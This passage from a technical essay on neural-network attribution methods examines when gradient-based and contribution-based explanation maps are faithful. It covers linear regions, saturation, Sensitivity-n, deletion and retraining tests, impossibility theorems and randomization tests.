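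*Not Just a Black Box* claims the equivalence for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is slightly too broad. A unit that caps its output at 1 is piecewise linear, but at an input of 2 its ratio of output to input is ½ and its slope is 0. The proof also assumes that the denominators include the biases, that the small constant people add to avoid division by zero is negligible, and that LRP starts from a score rather than a softmax probability. The equivalence doesn't cover several other LRP rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently.

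### Leaving the region

In a linear model, a feature's contribution is also the amount by which the output falls when the feature is set to zero. In the example network, feature 2 has a score of 4, so removing it should lower the output from 9 to 5. The actual output at (3, 0) is 14. Lowering x₂ to zero reduces the first unit's part of the output by 4, but the second unit switches on when x₂ drops below 1.5 and adds 9 by the time x₂ reaches zero. The score is therefore correct for small changes in x₂ but has the wrong sign for removing the feature.

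The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which Sundararajan and colleagues used to motivate Integrated Gradients, is an even simpler case. At x = 2, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the feature a score of 1, but input-times-gradient gives it 0, and the exact decomposition attributes the whole output to the bias outside the ReLU. This is called saturation, meaning that the feature has already had its full effect and increasing it further does nothing. Both scores are correct, because changing x slightly has no effect and setting it to zero removes the entire output.

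A unit that is off at the input can also matter if it is on at the baseline. *Not Just a Black Box* describes a small network whose output is 0.5 at the baseline, where both inputs are 0. When both inputs are −1, its only ReLU is off, the output is 0.1 and both partial derivatives are zero. DeepLIFT attributes one third of the 0.4 drop to the first input and two thirds to the second. Any method that uses only the gradient at the input gives both inputs a score of zero.

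Large networks also show evidence of saturation. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) darkened 30 photographs step by step and compared the activations inside Inception, a convolutional image classifier, with those for the original photographs. In the deepest layer examined, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance stayed below 0.01 until the photographs had lost about 40% of their brightness. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because cosine distance ignores the overall size of the activations. In a ReLU network without biases, dimming an image shrinks all activations in proportion, so the cosine distance would be exactly zero even though nothing saturates. But the paper also plots the Euclidean distance, which flattens near full brightness too.

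Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound how far the contribution methods can depart from input-times-gradient on smooth models. The bound covers methods that meet their three requirements, which leave only one possible map on a linear model. If a small change in the model can change the scores only slightly, such a method returns the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder of at most L·d·M/2. Here d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of the model, and L measures how much the scores can change when the model changes. A linear model has M = 0, so there is no remainder.

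They suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by rounding off the corners and letting the rounding shrink. But as the smooth model approaches the real network, the curvature at its corners grows without limit, and so does M. The bound then allows a remainder of any size. In the saturation example, the remainder is the whole score. So we can only find out how well the linear account holds for a given network by measuring it.

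### How large the regions are

A network with N ReLUs has up to 2^N activation patterns, although most never occur. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that for random weights, the average number of linear regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to N. Hanin and Rolnick also trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and counted the regions along lines through the black image and a training image. The count was close to N before training and stayed within a small factor of N afterwards. Integrated Gradients usually uses the black image as its baseline, so its path to a training image is part of such a line.

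The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, where N is the number of hidden units. For a network with 200 hidden units, this is between about 0.002 and 0.0075.

Lee and colleagues obtained similarly small values for a four-layer network that recognised 98% of the MNIST test digits. No two of the 10,000 test images lay in the same region, and all had different gradients. The median distance to the nearest boundary was 0.0006. Changing only its most sensitive pixel by 0.0053 was enough to move the median image out of its region. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common for this dataset, that change is less than two of the 255 steps between black and white.

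Convolutional networks also have many regions. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) presents an algorithm that finds every region along a path by jumping from one boundary to the next. For VGG8, a convolutional network trained on small colour photographs, it found roughly 78,000 regions on average. The number of regions also depends on how a network is trained. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that, on a toy dataset with two features, an ordinary classifier had more regions than networks trained with three other objectives.

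Removing a pixel, a patch or a word changes the input by far more than any of these distances. In a realistic network, almost every removal moves the input out of the region where the gradient is exact.

### How fast the gradient changes

Crossing a boundary between regions normally switches only one unit on or off, so the gradient might barely change. If so, the linear account would still hold approximately across many regions, and counting regions would exaggerate the problem.

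In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient varies with the input in networks with random weights. They first took networks with a single input and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring points had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one point was almost useless for predicting the next.

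They explain this by counting paths. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is active. Suppose each of two inputs activates half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both. Then half of the units active for the first input are also active for the second, so after L layers the two inputs share only 1/2^L of their active paths. This fraction is also the correlation between their gradients, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

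Skip connections slow this decline by adding a layer's input to its output, which lets part of the signal bypass the ReLUs. In a residual network, which has skip connections throughout, the correlation falls as (3/4)^L. With batch normalization, it falls only as 1/√L. If the network also divides each layer's contribution to the signal by 10, the predicted correlation after 100 layers is still 0.7.

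These theorems apply to untrained, fully connected networks, though Balduzzi and colleagues observed the same effect in untrained convolutional networks on real images and expect training to reduce it. The assumption about shared units describes two typical inputs rather than two nearly identical ones. So the 1/2^L result is a reason to expect the gradients of different images to be unrelated, but it doesn't show how far from an image its gradient map remains usable.

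Lee and colleagues tested this on a trained 18-layer residual network that classifies photographs into 256 categories. For each of 1,024 test images, they searched for the altered version whose gradient differed most from the original's, changing no pixel by more than 8/256 of its range. The predicted class changed for only 42 images, but in the examples they display, the gradient maps changed in shape and intensity. Two images that look alike and get the same prediction can therefore have different gradient maps, each exact for its own input.

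Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the speckle in gradient maps is real. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the speckle reflects sharp changes in the network's function, and that ReLUs are a main cause. They measured speckle by a map's average spatial frequency, which is higher for finer detail. They trained convolutional networks that differed only in their activation function, replacing the ReLU with versions whose corner is rounded to different degrees.

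On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ReLU network's gradient maps had an average frequency of 0.390 (in the paper's units), which SmoothGrad reduced to 0.286. With a strongly rounded activation function, the raw gradient maps averaged 0.202, and SmoothGrad hardly changed them. Rounding ReLU's corner gives cleaner maps because it makes the network's function smoother, whereas SmoothGrad averages away some of the function's behaviour without changing the function itself.

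Mehrpanah and colleagues measure unfaithfulness by the difference in frequency between an attribution map and the raw gradient map, so the gradient has a perfect score by definition. Grad-CAM has the largest gap on ResNet50, a common image classifier, with a frequency of 0.133 against 0.263 for the gradient.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, it treats the sensitivity as the truth, so it counts a correct contribution as unfaithful if it is smoother or rougher than the sensitivity. Second, it compares only frequencies. Shifting or rotating a map doesn't affect the result, which the researchers list as an advantage, but a gradient map shifted from the dog to the lawn beside it is no longer faithful. The experiment with rounded ReLUs is good evidence about where speckle comes from, but the ranking of methods is much weaker evidence about which to believe.

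### Why one score per feature is not enough

A linear model in d features has d weights and a bias, which is one number more than an attribution map with d scores. Srinivas and Fleuret turned this into an impossibility result for piecewise linear functions. They consider two conditions:

- **Weak dependence.** Within one linear region, the map depends only on the weights and the constant of that region, and not on where in the region the input lies.
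- **Completeness, in a broad sense.** Some fixed formula recovers the output f(x) from the map and the input. Alternatively, it recovers f(x) − f(x′) from the maps and inputs of both x and a baseline x′.

The second condition is easier to meet than the usual completeness condition, because the formula needn't be a sum. The gradient map satisfies the first condition and Integrated Gradients satisfies the second. No map satisfies both for piecewise linear functions in general.

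By the first condition, the method turns the d + 1 numbers that describe a region into d scores, so two different linear functions must share the same map. Given the same map and input, the formula in the second condition returns the same output for both functions at every point of the region. But two linear functions that agree throughout a region are identical, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

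With a baseline x′, the formula has to recover only the difference between the outputs at x and x′. If both points lie in the same region, the constant cancels, and the gradient times x − x′ gives this difference. If they lie in different regions, the two constants generally don't cancel, and neither gradient map contains them. The conflict doesn't arise in a linear model, which has only one region, or in a ReLU network without biases, where all the constants are zero.

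The proof has a small gap. It assumes that d + 1 numbers can't be encoded in d, but interleaving their decimal digits packs two numbers into one. A map built this way would change erratically with small changes in the weights, and nobody could read it. If the map has to vary continuously with the weights, two different functions must share a map, and the proof holds.

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The function is zero elsewhere, so it has jumps that no ReLU network can reproduce exactly. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives (10, 6) at the point (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking changes because the path to (1.5, 1.5) runs mostly through the region where x₂ has the larger weight, so x₂ accounts for more of the change from the baseline. Srinivas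 and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive, since the output is more sensitive to x₁ at both points. But sensitivity and contribution are different quantities, and they can rank features differently even on a linear model. Unlike on a linear model, multiplying the sensitivities by the distance moved doesn't give the contributions here, because the weights differ between the input and the baseline.

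Srinivas and Fleuret solve this by scoring the biases as well. The gradient and the bias terms b_j · ∂f/∂b_j together satisfy both conditions, since they are constant within a region and are enough to recover the output exactly. This adds one score for every unit in the network. Each unit in a convolutional layer has a position in the image, so the bias terms can be displayed as further maps. Srinivas and Fleuret add these to the input-times-gradient map to get a single heatmap, which they call FullGrad.

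FullGrad did well in Srinivas and Fleuret's tests. Blacking out the pixels with the lowest FullGrad scores changed the output less than blacking out those ranked lowest by the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients or Grad-CAM. But they take absolute values and rescale each map before adding the maps together, so the total no longer equals the output. They acknowledge that their theorem also applies to FullGrad when it is reduced to a map with one score per pixel.

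### Building networks that fit the linear account better

Lee and colleagues tried to enlarge the regions by training with a penalty that pushes the boundaries away from the training images. On MNIST, this raised the median distance to the nearest boundary from 0.0006 to 0.0092 without reducing accuracy. When they accepted a loss of one percentage point in accuracy, the distance rose to 0.0297, but some of the regions then contained both 1s and 7s. The gain was much smaller on the residual network for photographs, where the median of the largest gradient change they could find fell about 6%, from 1,118 to 1,047.

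In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by any positive k multiplies the activation of every unit, and therefore the output, by k, so f(kx) = k·f(x). Srinivas and Fleuret use this property to show that the input-times-gradient scores add up exactly to the output. The output for an all-zeros input is zero, so the scores are complete with a baseline of zero. Scaling the input also switches no unit on or off, so the gradient is the same along the line from the baseline to the input. Input-times-gradient therefore gives exactly the same map as Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, and it requires computing only one gradient.

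A ReLU network without biases can't represent 1 − ReLU(1 − x), because its output can't level off as the input is scaled up from zero. Dimming an image never changes the network's predicted class, and a black image scores zero for every class.

Complete scores also don't necessarily predict the effect of removing a single feature. For positive inputs, a ReLU network without biases can compute the earlier example min(x₁, x₂) as x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁). At (1, 3), input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients both attribute the whole output to the first feature, but setting the second feature to zero also reduces the output to zero.

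Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) changed the network's units in *B-cos Networks*. An ordinary unit computes w·x. A B-cos unit has a weight vector of length 1 and multiplies w·x by |cos(x, w)|^(B−1), where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights, and B is a setting above 1. The unit responds strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images. The network has no biases, so if one treats each cosine factor as a fixed number, the whole network becomes a single matrix times the input, and the matrix entries provide the explanation. The resulting maps are much easier to recognise than ordinary gradient maps, and the researchers report accuracy similar to that of conventional networks on ImageNet.

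The matrix reproduces the output exactly, but it isn't the gradient, because the cosine factors also change with the input. For example, a single unit with B = 2, weights (1, 0) and input (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6 and an output of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. With the cosine fixed, the weights are (0.6, 0) and the contributions are (1.8, 0), so the second feature appears to play no part. But setting it to zero raises the output from 1.8 to 3, because the input then points along the weights. The true gradient is (0.984, −0.288), so input-times-gradient gives contributions of (2.952, −1.152). These also add up to 1.8, so both maps are complete, but only input-times-gradient shows that the second feature lowers the output.

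### Language models

Most large language models aren't piecewise linear, but researchers make them linear for one prompt at a time by fixing some of their internal quantities. Two of these are the attention pattern, which determines how much information each word receives from each earlier word, and the normalization factor, which rescales the activations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze both at their values for the prompt and replace the model's other nonlinear layers with a trained substitute made of more interpretable units, called features. The direct effect of one active feature on the input of a later one is then its activation times a fixed weight, as in a linear model. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, keeps the original layers but freezes their nonlinear factors too, which yields matrices that reproduce the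 model's output for that prompt almost to rounding error. Freezing leaves out how the model arrived at the frozen values. If a model copies a name from an earlier sentence, the linear account can trace the name to the output, but it can't explain why the model attended to that name over another. It also doesn't predict what happens after someone edits the prompt, since the edit may change the attention pattern. In circuit tracing, the substitute layers also reproduce the originals imperfectly, and the analysis includes the difference as an unexplained error term.

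## Whether the scores add up when features are removed

Suppose an attribution map gives two words in a film review scores of 2 and 3. A reader will expect removing the first word to lower the output by 2, removing the second to lower it by 3, and removing both to lower it by 5. On a linear model, the contribution methods give scores that match these changes. When features interact, no map can match the change in output for every removal, and methods differ in which removals they match.

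### Completeness and Sensitivity-n

Removing a set of features means setting them to their baseline values and leaving the rest unchanged. Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′), the fall in output from removing all d features. Ancona and colleagues extended this condition to smaller sets. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of exactly n features, the scores in the set add up to the fall in output from removing that set. Sensitivity-d is the same as completeness. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition, since its scores are the effects of removing one feature at a time.

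Ancona and colleagues compare input-times-gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion, all with a zero baseline. They prove that these methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear.

For a linear model, all five methods give feature i the score w_i x_i. Setting some features to zero removes exactly those terms from the output, so the output falls by the sum of their scores, however many features are removed.

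For the other direction, suppose a method's scores are correct for every set at every input. Removing all features lowers the output by the sum of all the scores. Removing all except feature i lowers it by the sum of the others. Subtracting one from the other leaves the score of feature i:

R_i = f(0, …, x_i, …, 0) − f(0)

The score for feature i depends only on x_i, so we can call it h_i(x_i). By completeness, f(x) = f(0) + h₁(x₁) + … + h_d(x_d). The model is a sum of one function per feature, so the features don't interact.

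Such a model needn't be linear. The published proof relies on the false assumption that every nonlinear model has two features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The model x₁² + x₂² is a counterexample. At (1, 2) its output is 5, and occlusion gives scores of (1, 4), which add up to the drop in output for any set of removed features. Input-times-gradient gives (2, 8), which is too large for every removal.

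To finish the proof, we need input-times-gradient, whose score is x_i·h_i′(x_i), to pass as well. Passing at every input requires x_i·h_i′(x_i) = h_i(x_i), so the ratio h_i(x_i)/x_i is constant on each side of zero. Each h_i is therefore a straight line on each side, possibly with a kink at zero. For example, all five methods pass on ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), which has such kinks. The theorem therefore holds if the model has no kink at the baseline. It also holds if the features never cross the baseline, as with pixel values, which are never below a black baseline of zero, because the model is then linear on every input it can receive.

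### One score for an interaction

The simplest interaction is a product. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ outputs 3 at (1, 1). With a baseline of zero, removing either feature alone lowers the output to 1, a drop of 2, and removing both lowers it to 0, a drop of 3.

| Method | Scores | Sum | One feature removed (drop of 2) | Both removed (drop of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (2, 2) | 4 | correct | 1 too high |
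| Input-times-gradient | (2, 2) | 4 | correct | 1 too high |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0.5 too low | correct |
| Shapley values | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0.5 too low | correct |

The partial derivative for x₁ is 1 + x₂, which is 2 at the input. It rises from 1 to 2 along the line from the baseline, so Integrated Gradients uses the average, 1.5. Occlusion and input-times-gradient credit the full product x₁x₂ to each feature, while the other two methods credit half of it to each.

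No method can satisfy both Sensitivity-1, which requires scores of 2 and 2, and Sensitivity-2, which requires a total of 3. The least-squares compromise scores each feature 5/3, which is off by 1/3 for every removal.

Deng and colleagues write occlusion, Shapley values and several related methods with one formula. A feature's score is a weighted sum of its effects on the output, one for each set of other features that could be present. In the example, feature 1 adds 1 to the output when feature 2 is absent and 2 when it is present. Occlusion uses only the effect of 2, while the Shapley value averages both effects. On a linear model, the effect of feature i is always w_i(x_i − x′_i), so any weights that add up to 1 give the same score.

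Interactions among many features make the conflict worse for single removals. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) studies how small the total error over all possible removals can be for a product of d features. The paper computes the squared error for up to 20 features and conjectures that it grows exponentially with d. Least squares confirms this when every feature equals 1. Removing any features lowers the output from 1 to 0, so if each feature has score r, removing k of them gives an error of 1 − kr. The total squared error is smallest at r = 2/(d + 1), where it equals 2^d/(d + 1) − 1.

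The average squared error per set is below 1/(d + 1) and shrinks as features are added, because the number of sets also grows as 2^d. Most sets contain about half of the features, and the scores in each add up to nearly 1, as they should. The error is concentrated in the small sets. With 20 features, each feature gets a score of about 0.095, although removing any one of them reduces the output to zero.

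### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes features from highest score to lowest, and a faster fall in output is taken as a sign of a better attribution map. On a linear model, removing k features lowers the output by the sum of their contributions, w_i(x_i − x′_i). Removing features from largest contribution to smallest therefore gives the largest possible total drop after every step, so the test has a known best answer.

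In the running example, the contributions are (2, −3, 2) and the output is 2. Removing feature 1, then 3, then 2 changes the output to 0, then −2, then 1. Ranking by absolute value would remove feature 2 first and raise the output to 5.

A gradient map can also score poorly on a deletion test despite being faithful, because the test measures contributions. In the example of two investments, the map ranks the second one higher, so the test removes it first and the prediction falls by $10,000 instead of $105,000. The test also counts features such as the weight of the empty bowl, which the model uses even though it is unrelated to the label.

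*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the reverse procedure, an insertion test, which starts from a baseline such as a blurred image and adds features in order from highest score to lowest. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) runs the test twice, once adding the highest-scored features first and once the lowest, and reports the area between the two curves. On a linear model, ranking features by contribution maximises this area because it gives the highest possible output at every step of one curve and the lowest at every step of the other.

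When features interact, there may be no best order in which to remove them. Take f = 3·max(x₁, x₂) + 2x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The best single feature to remove is x₃, which lowers the output by 2, while removing x₁ or x₂ alone has no effect because the maximum is still 1. But the best pair to remove is x₁ and x₂, which lowers the output by 3. No order is best at both steps, so an attribution map can score higher than another after one removal and lower after two.

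Ancona and colleagues observed this on a convolutional network with sigmoid units that was classifying a handwritten zero. Removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 removals, following the Integrated Gradients ranking did. They concluded that occlusion better describes each feature in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the effect of many features together.

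### How large the error is on trained networks

To find out how far real networks depart from Sensitivity-n, Ancona and colleagues drew 100 random sets of n features for each input and computed the correlation between the sum of the scores and the change in output. They varied n from one to about 80% of the features and averaged the results over about a thousand inputs per dataset. These 2017 experiments covered three kinds of task:

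- **Handwritten digits (MNIST).** They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one, each with four different activation functions. All the networks recognised about 98% or 99% of the test digits.
- **Photographs.** They used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 80.5%, and the much larger Inception V3 on images like those in ImageNet.
- **Film reviews (IMDB).** They trained a shallow fully connected network and an LSTM, a network that reads the words in order, to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

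Occlusion had a perfect correlation for single features, by definition, and the correlation fell steadily in every experiment as more features were removed. On the simpler models it stayed fairly high even for medium-sized sets. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP were better for larger sets, except that LRP failed on networks with sigmoid activations or softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU.

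DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients gave very similar results except on the LSTM, which multiplies some of its internal signals together. The version of DeepLIFT in this comparison isn't complete on such networks. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂). At (3, 2), the output is 4, but DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 4, for a total of 8.

On the shallow network for film reviews, all the methods agreed and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every n. The network was nearly linear, with each word adding to the output almost independently of its context. It classified 87.3% of the reviews correctly, the same as the LSTM. So a network with nonlinear units can still behave like a linear model, and a test like this one can detect when it does.

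At the other extreme, on Inception V3, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a feature's effect wrong. Ancona and colleagues connect these errors to the speckle in the methods' attribution maps.

The test misses some errors because, for a fixed n, multiplying every score by the same positive number or adding the same number to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. On a linear model, the mistaken formula for Integrated Gradients with the extra factor of ½ would get a perfect correlation, even though every predicted drop is half the true one. A high correlation therefore shows that the scores rank sets of equal size well, but not that the scores add up.

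The choice of baseline also affects the results. Ancona and colleagues scaled the digit images so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, which made their zero baseline a medium grey. Removing a background pixel therefore changed the image as much as removing a stroke pixel. This may help explain why Integrated Gradients highlighted the empty middle of the handwritten zero.

### Newer tests

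Researchers still use this approach. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* includes Sensitivity-n among its measures, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes a popular measure, fidelity, which is also a correlation between summed scores and output changes. The first paper cautions that some removal tests favour methods that work by removing features. In the interaction example, occlusion is bound to score best on any test based on single removals, because its scores come from the same removals.

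A procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain) addresses the objection that altered pictures don't resemble the training data. It removes the highest-scoring features from the whole dataset and retrains the network. If the retrained network is much less accurate, those features must have been important. Hooker and colleagues, who introduced ROAR in 2019, reported that many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

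Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, but they attribute it to the test. ROAR removes features with the highest signed scores first, so those with large negative scores remain. In the running example, ROAR would remove feature 2 last, although its contribution is the largest in absolute value. Part of a kite might get a negative score because it is even better evidence for another class. After retraining, the network can use that part to recognise the kite.

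Their main alternative keeps the highest-scoring features and retrains only the last layer of the network. A companion test removes features in order of absolute score. A good map should give high accuracy in the first test and low accuracy in the second, so their metric is the area between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet, they obtained the following values for ResNet50 (a convolutional network) and Swin-T (a transformer).

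| Method | ResNet50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Input-times-gradient | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

On ResNet50, the methods that estimate contributions mostly rank ahead, which is roughly what a linear model would suggest for tests that remove features. On Swin-T, Integrated Gradients was almost indistinguishable from a random ranking. Cai and colleagues suggest two causes, saturation along the path from the baseline and interaction between features. They illustrate interaction with (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives both features zero because the gradient is zero everywhere on the line from the baseline, yet removing either one raises the output from 0 to 1.

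Adding noise to the path doesn't fix this in their own example, although they argue that it does. The partial derivative for x₁ is 2(x₁ − x₂), which averages zero if the noise does. Shapley values are also zero here, since feature 1 adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second. The noisy version clearly did better on Swin-T, but the reason is unknown.

The way Cai and colleagues validate their tests is also somewhat circular. They expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the gradient, and they count Integrated Gradients coming first as evidence for the new tests. A linear model would allow an independent check, because the correct contributions are known in advance.

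### The impossibility theorem

People often use attribution maps to answer practical questions about a model. A rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a slightly higher income would improve their score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for questions like this, a large group of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing. The theorem has three main premises:

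- **The method is complete.** Besides a single baseline, this covers methods that compare the output with its average over a distribution of baselines.
- **The method is linear.** If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function.
- **The class of possible models is moderately rich.** It contains functions that can rise or fall near the input and compensate for this elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

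Two models with a single feature are enough to show the idea behind the proof:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. By completeness, the feature's score is 1 in both cases. But f rises at the input with a slope of 1, while g peaks at x = 0.5 and falls at the input with a slope of −1.

Anyone who sees only the map must answer "the output would rise" with the same probability p for both models, so they are right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities of being right add up to 1, as they do for a coin flip. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. With a distribution of baselines, f and g must also have the same average output, which is possible if they can bend further away from the input.

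This problem doesn't arise for a linear model, because only one straight line passes through two points. If x_i differs from its baseline value x′_i, dividing the score by x_i − x′_i gives the weight w_i, which fully determines how feature i affects the output. The function g is ruled out because it isn't linear.

One reply is that the theorem shows only that contributions don't measure sensitivity. Integrated Gradients correctly shows that the output is 1 higher than at the baseline for both models, and whether the output would rise further is a different question. This seems right to me, but it doesn't justify the way people use these maps. When features interact, a complete map can also misstate what happens if someone removes a feature, which is what contributions are supposed to measure.

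Dropping completeness doesn't help by itself. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's method of averaging the output over the other features isn't complete, but its score for a one-feature model is the model's output at the input, which is again 1 for both f and g.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. At x = 1.1, f returns 1.1 and g returns 0.9, which answers the question for that change in the feature. This approach is hard to improve on when the question involves only one or two features.

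### The case for the gradient

The theorem doesn't cover the gradient map, which isn't complete. The gradient distinguishes f from g, since it is 1 for one and −1 for the other. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) argues that the gradient should be the method of choice for differentiable models with continuous features.

They call a map locally quantitatively faithful if the scores s predict the effect of a small change h in the input:

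f(x + h) = f(x) + h·s + e(h)

Here e(h) is an error that must shrink faster than h as h approaches zero. They prove that the gradient is the only map that meets this condition, and the proof is short because the condition is essentially the definition of a derivative. So the result makes the gradient's meaning precise, but it can't show that an explanation should be about small changes. On a linear model, the error is zero for changes of any size.

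Potyka and colleagues tested several attribution methods on logistic regression, which is a linear model followed by a sigmoid. On three datasets, about diabetes, forged banknotes and breast cancer, they computed the rank correlation between each method's scores and the model's weights. The gradient's correlation was exactly 1 on all three, because the gradient is the weights multiplied by a single positive number, which doesn't change their ranking. LIME's was between 0.976 and 1. SHAP's was 0.166, −0.073 and 0.272, and they conclude that SHAP doesn't capture the classifier's behaviour at all.

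That conclusion doesn't follow. Shapley values on a linear model are w_i(x_i − μ_i), so their sign flips when a feature drops below its average. In the running example, the weights are (2, −1, 0.5) and the exact Shapley values are (−2, −2, 1). The rank correlation between them is zero, even though both are correct. The experiment shows that SHAP doesn't return sensitivities, which it wasn't designed to do. LIME's near-perfect result is surprising for the version that divides features into bins, because its scores can have the opposite sign to the weights. Potyka and colleagues probably used LIME without the bins.

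The gradient also has a limit on complex models. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models a user considers possible and ask how many the explanation rules out. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could classify a random sample of other inputs further than the prediction alone does.

If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient isn't informative, because it fixes the slope at only one point and the function can bend arbitrarily sharply right next to it. SHAP is also uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both classes are widely used, so the result doesn't depend on a few contrived functions. Günther and colleagues also show that a finite number of explanations doesn't solve the problem.

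Both methods become informative when the possible models are simple enough. Limiting the depth of the trees is enough for SHAP, while the gradient requires the model's slopes and curvature to be small. Suppose a feature's partial derivative is 2 and the curvature is at most 1. Increasing the feature by h then changes the output by 2h, give or take h²/2, so an increase of 0.5 raises the output by between 0.875 and 1.125. A linear model has no curvature, so the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest publishing explanations alongside information about the model's stability. Their results concern tabular data, and they leave image classifiers to future work.

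*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, even for linear models, no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features. If two features are always equal in the training data, the models 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 2x₂ make identical predictions on it, and training might produce either. A faithful ranking has to put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, so retraining can change the ranking. The scores can still be exactly right for each model, but we can't learn anything about the data from the order of the two features.

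## Whether the map depends on what the model has learned

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its output for a photograph closely resembles some attribution maps of a trained network. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even if the outline comes from the photograph alone. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the model has learned.

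### The two randomization tests

The model randomization test computes the map for an image twice, once with the trained weights and once with random ones, and compares the results. The cascading version randomizes the weights one layer or block at a time, from the output layer down, until no trained weights remain. The independent version randomizes a single layer and keeps the trained weights in the others.

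In the data randomization test, researchers shuffle the training labels and train a second network on them. A large network can memorise the shuffled labels, but it can't learn how images relate to labels, because shuffling destroys that relationship. The researchers then compare the two networks' maps for the same images. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the map for a scan stays the same, it didn't explain anything about the relationship between the scan and the correct diagnosis.

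Both tests rest on the premise that a map can't explain the weights if it stays the same when the weights change. This is hard to dispute, but it only covers maps that don't change at all. Most maps change to some extent, and the premise doesn't specify how much change is enough.

### What a linear model predicts

On a linear model, the gradient map is the weight vector w. If we replace w with unrelated random weights, the map becomes those weights, so the gradient passes the test. SmoothGrad returns the same map, so it passes too. VarGrad fails because its scores on a linear model are zero whatever the weights are.

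Input-times-gradient maps contain the image as a factor. Take two linear models with independent, random, zero-mean weights u and v. For an image x, their maps are x_i u_i and x_i v_i. We can measure how similar the maps are by their correlation across pixels, writing E for an average over pixels and weights.

The covariance of the two signed maps is E[x²]E[u]E[v] − (E[x])²E[u]E[v]. This is zero because E[u] and E[v] are zero, so the maps are uncorrelated.

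People often display absolute values, however. The product of the two absolute scores averages E[x²](E|u|)², and each map averages E|x|·E|u|. The covariance is therefore (E|u|)² Var|x|. Dividing by the variance of one map gives the correlation:

r = (E|u|)² Var|x| / (E[x²]E[u²] − (E|x|)²(E|u|)²)

The weights of the two models are unrelated, so this correlation comes only from the image. If all pixels were equally bright, Var|x| and r would both be zero.

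Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit on a black background are 0. Suppose 80% are 0 and the other 20% are 1. Then E|x| and E[x²] are both 0.2, and Var|x| is 0.16. For standard Gaussian weights, E[u²] is 1 and (E|u|)² is 2/π, or about 0.637. The correlation is 0.102/0.175, or about 0.58.

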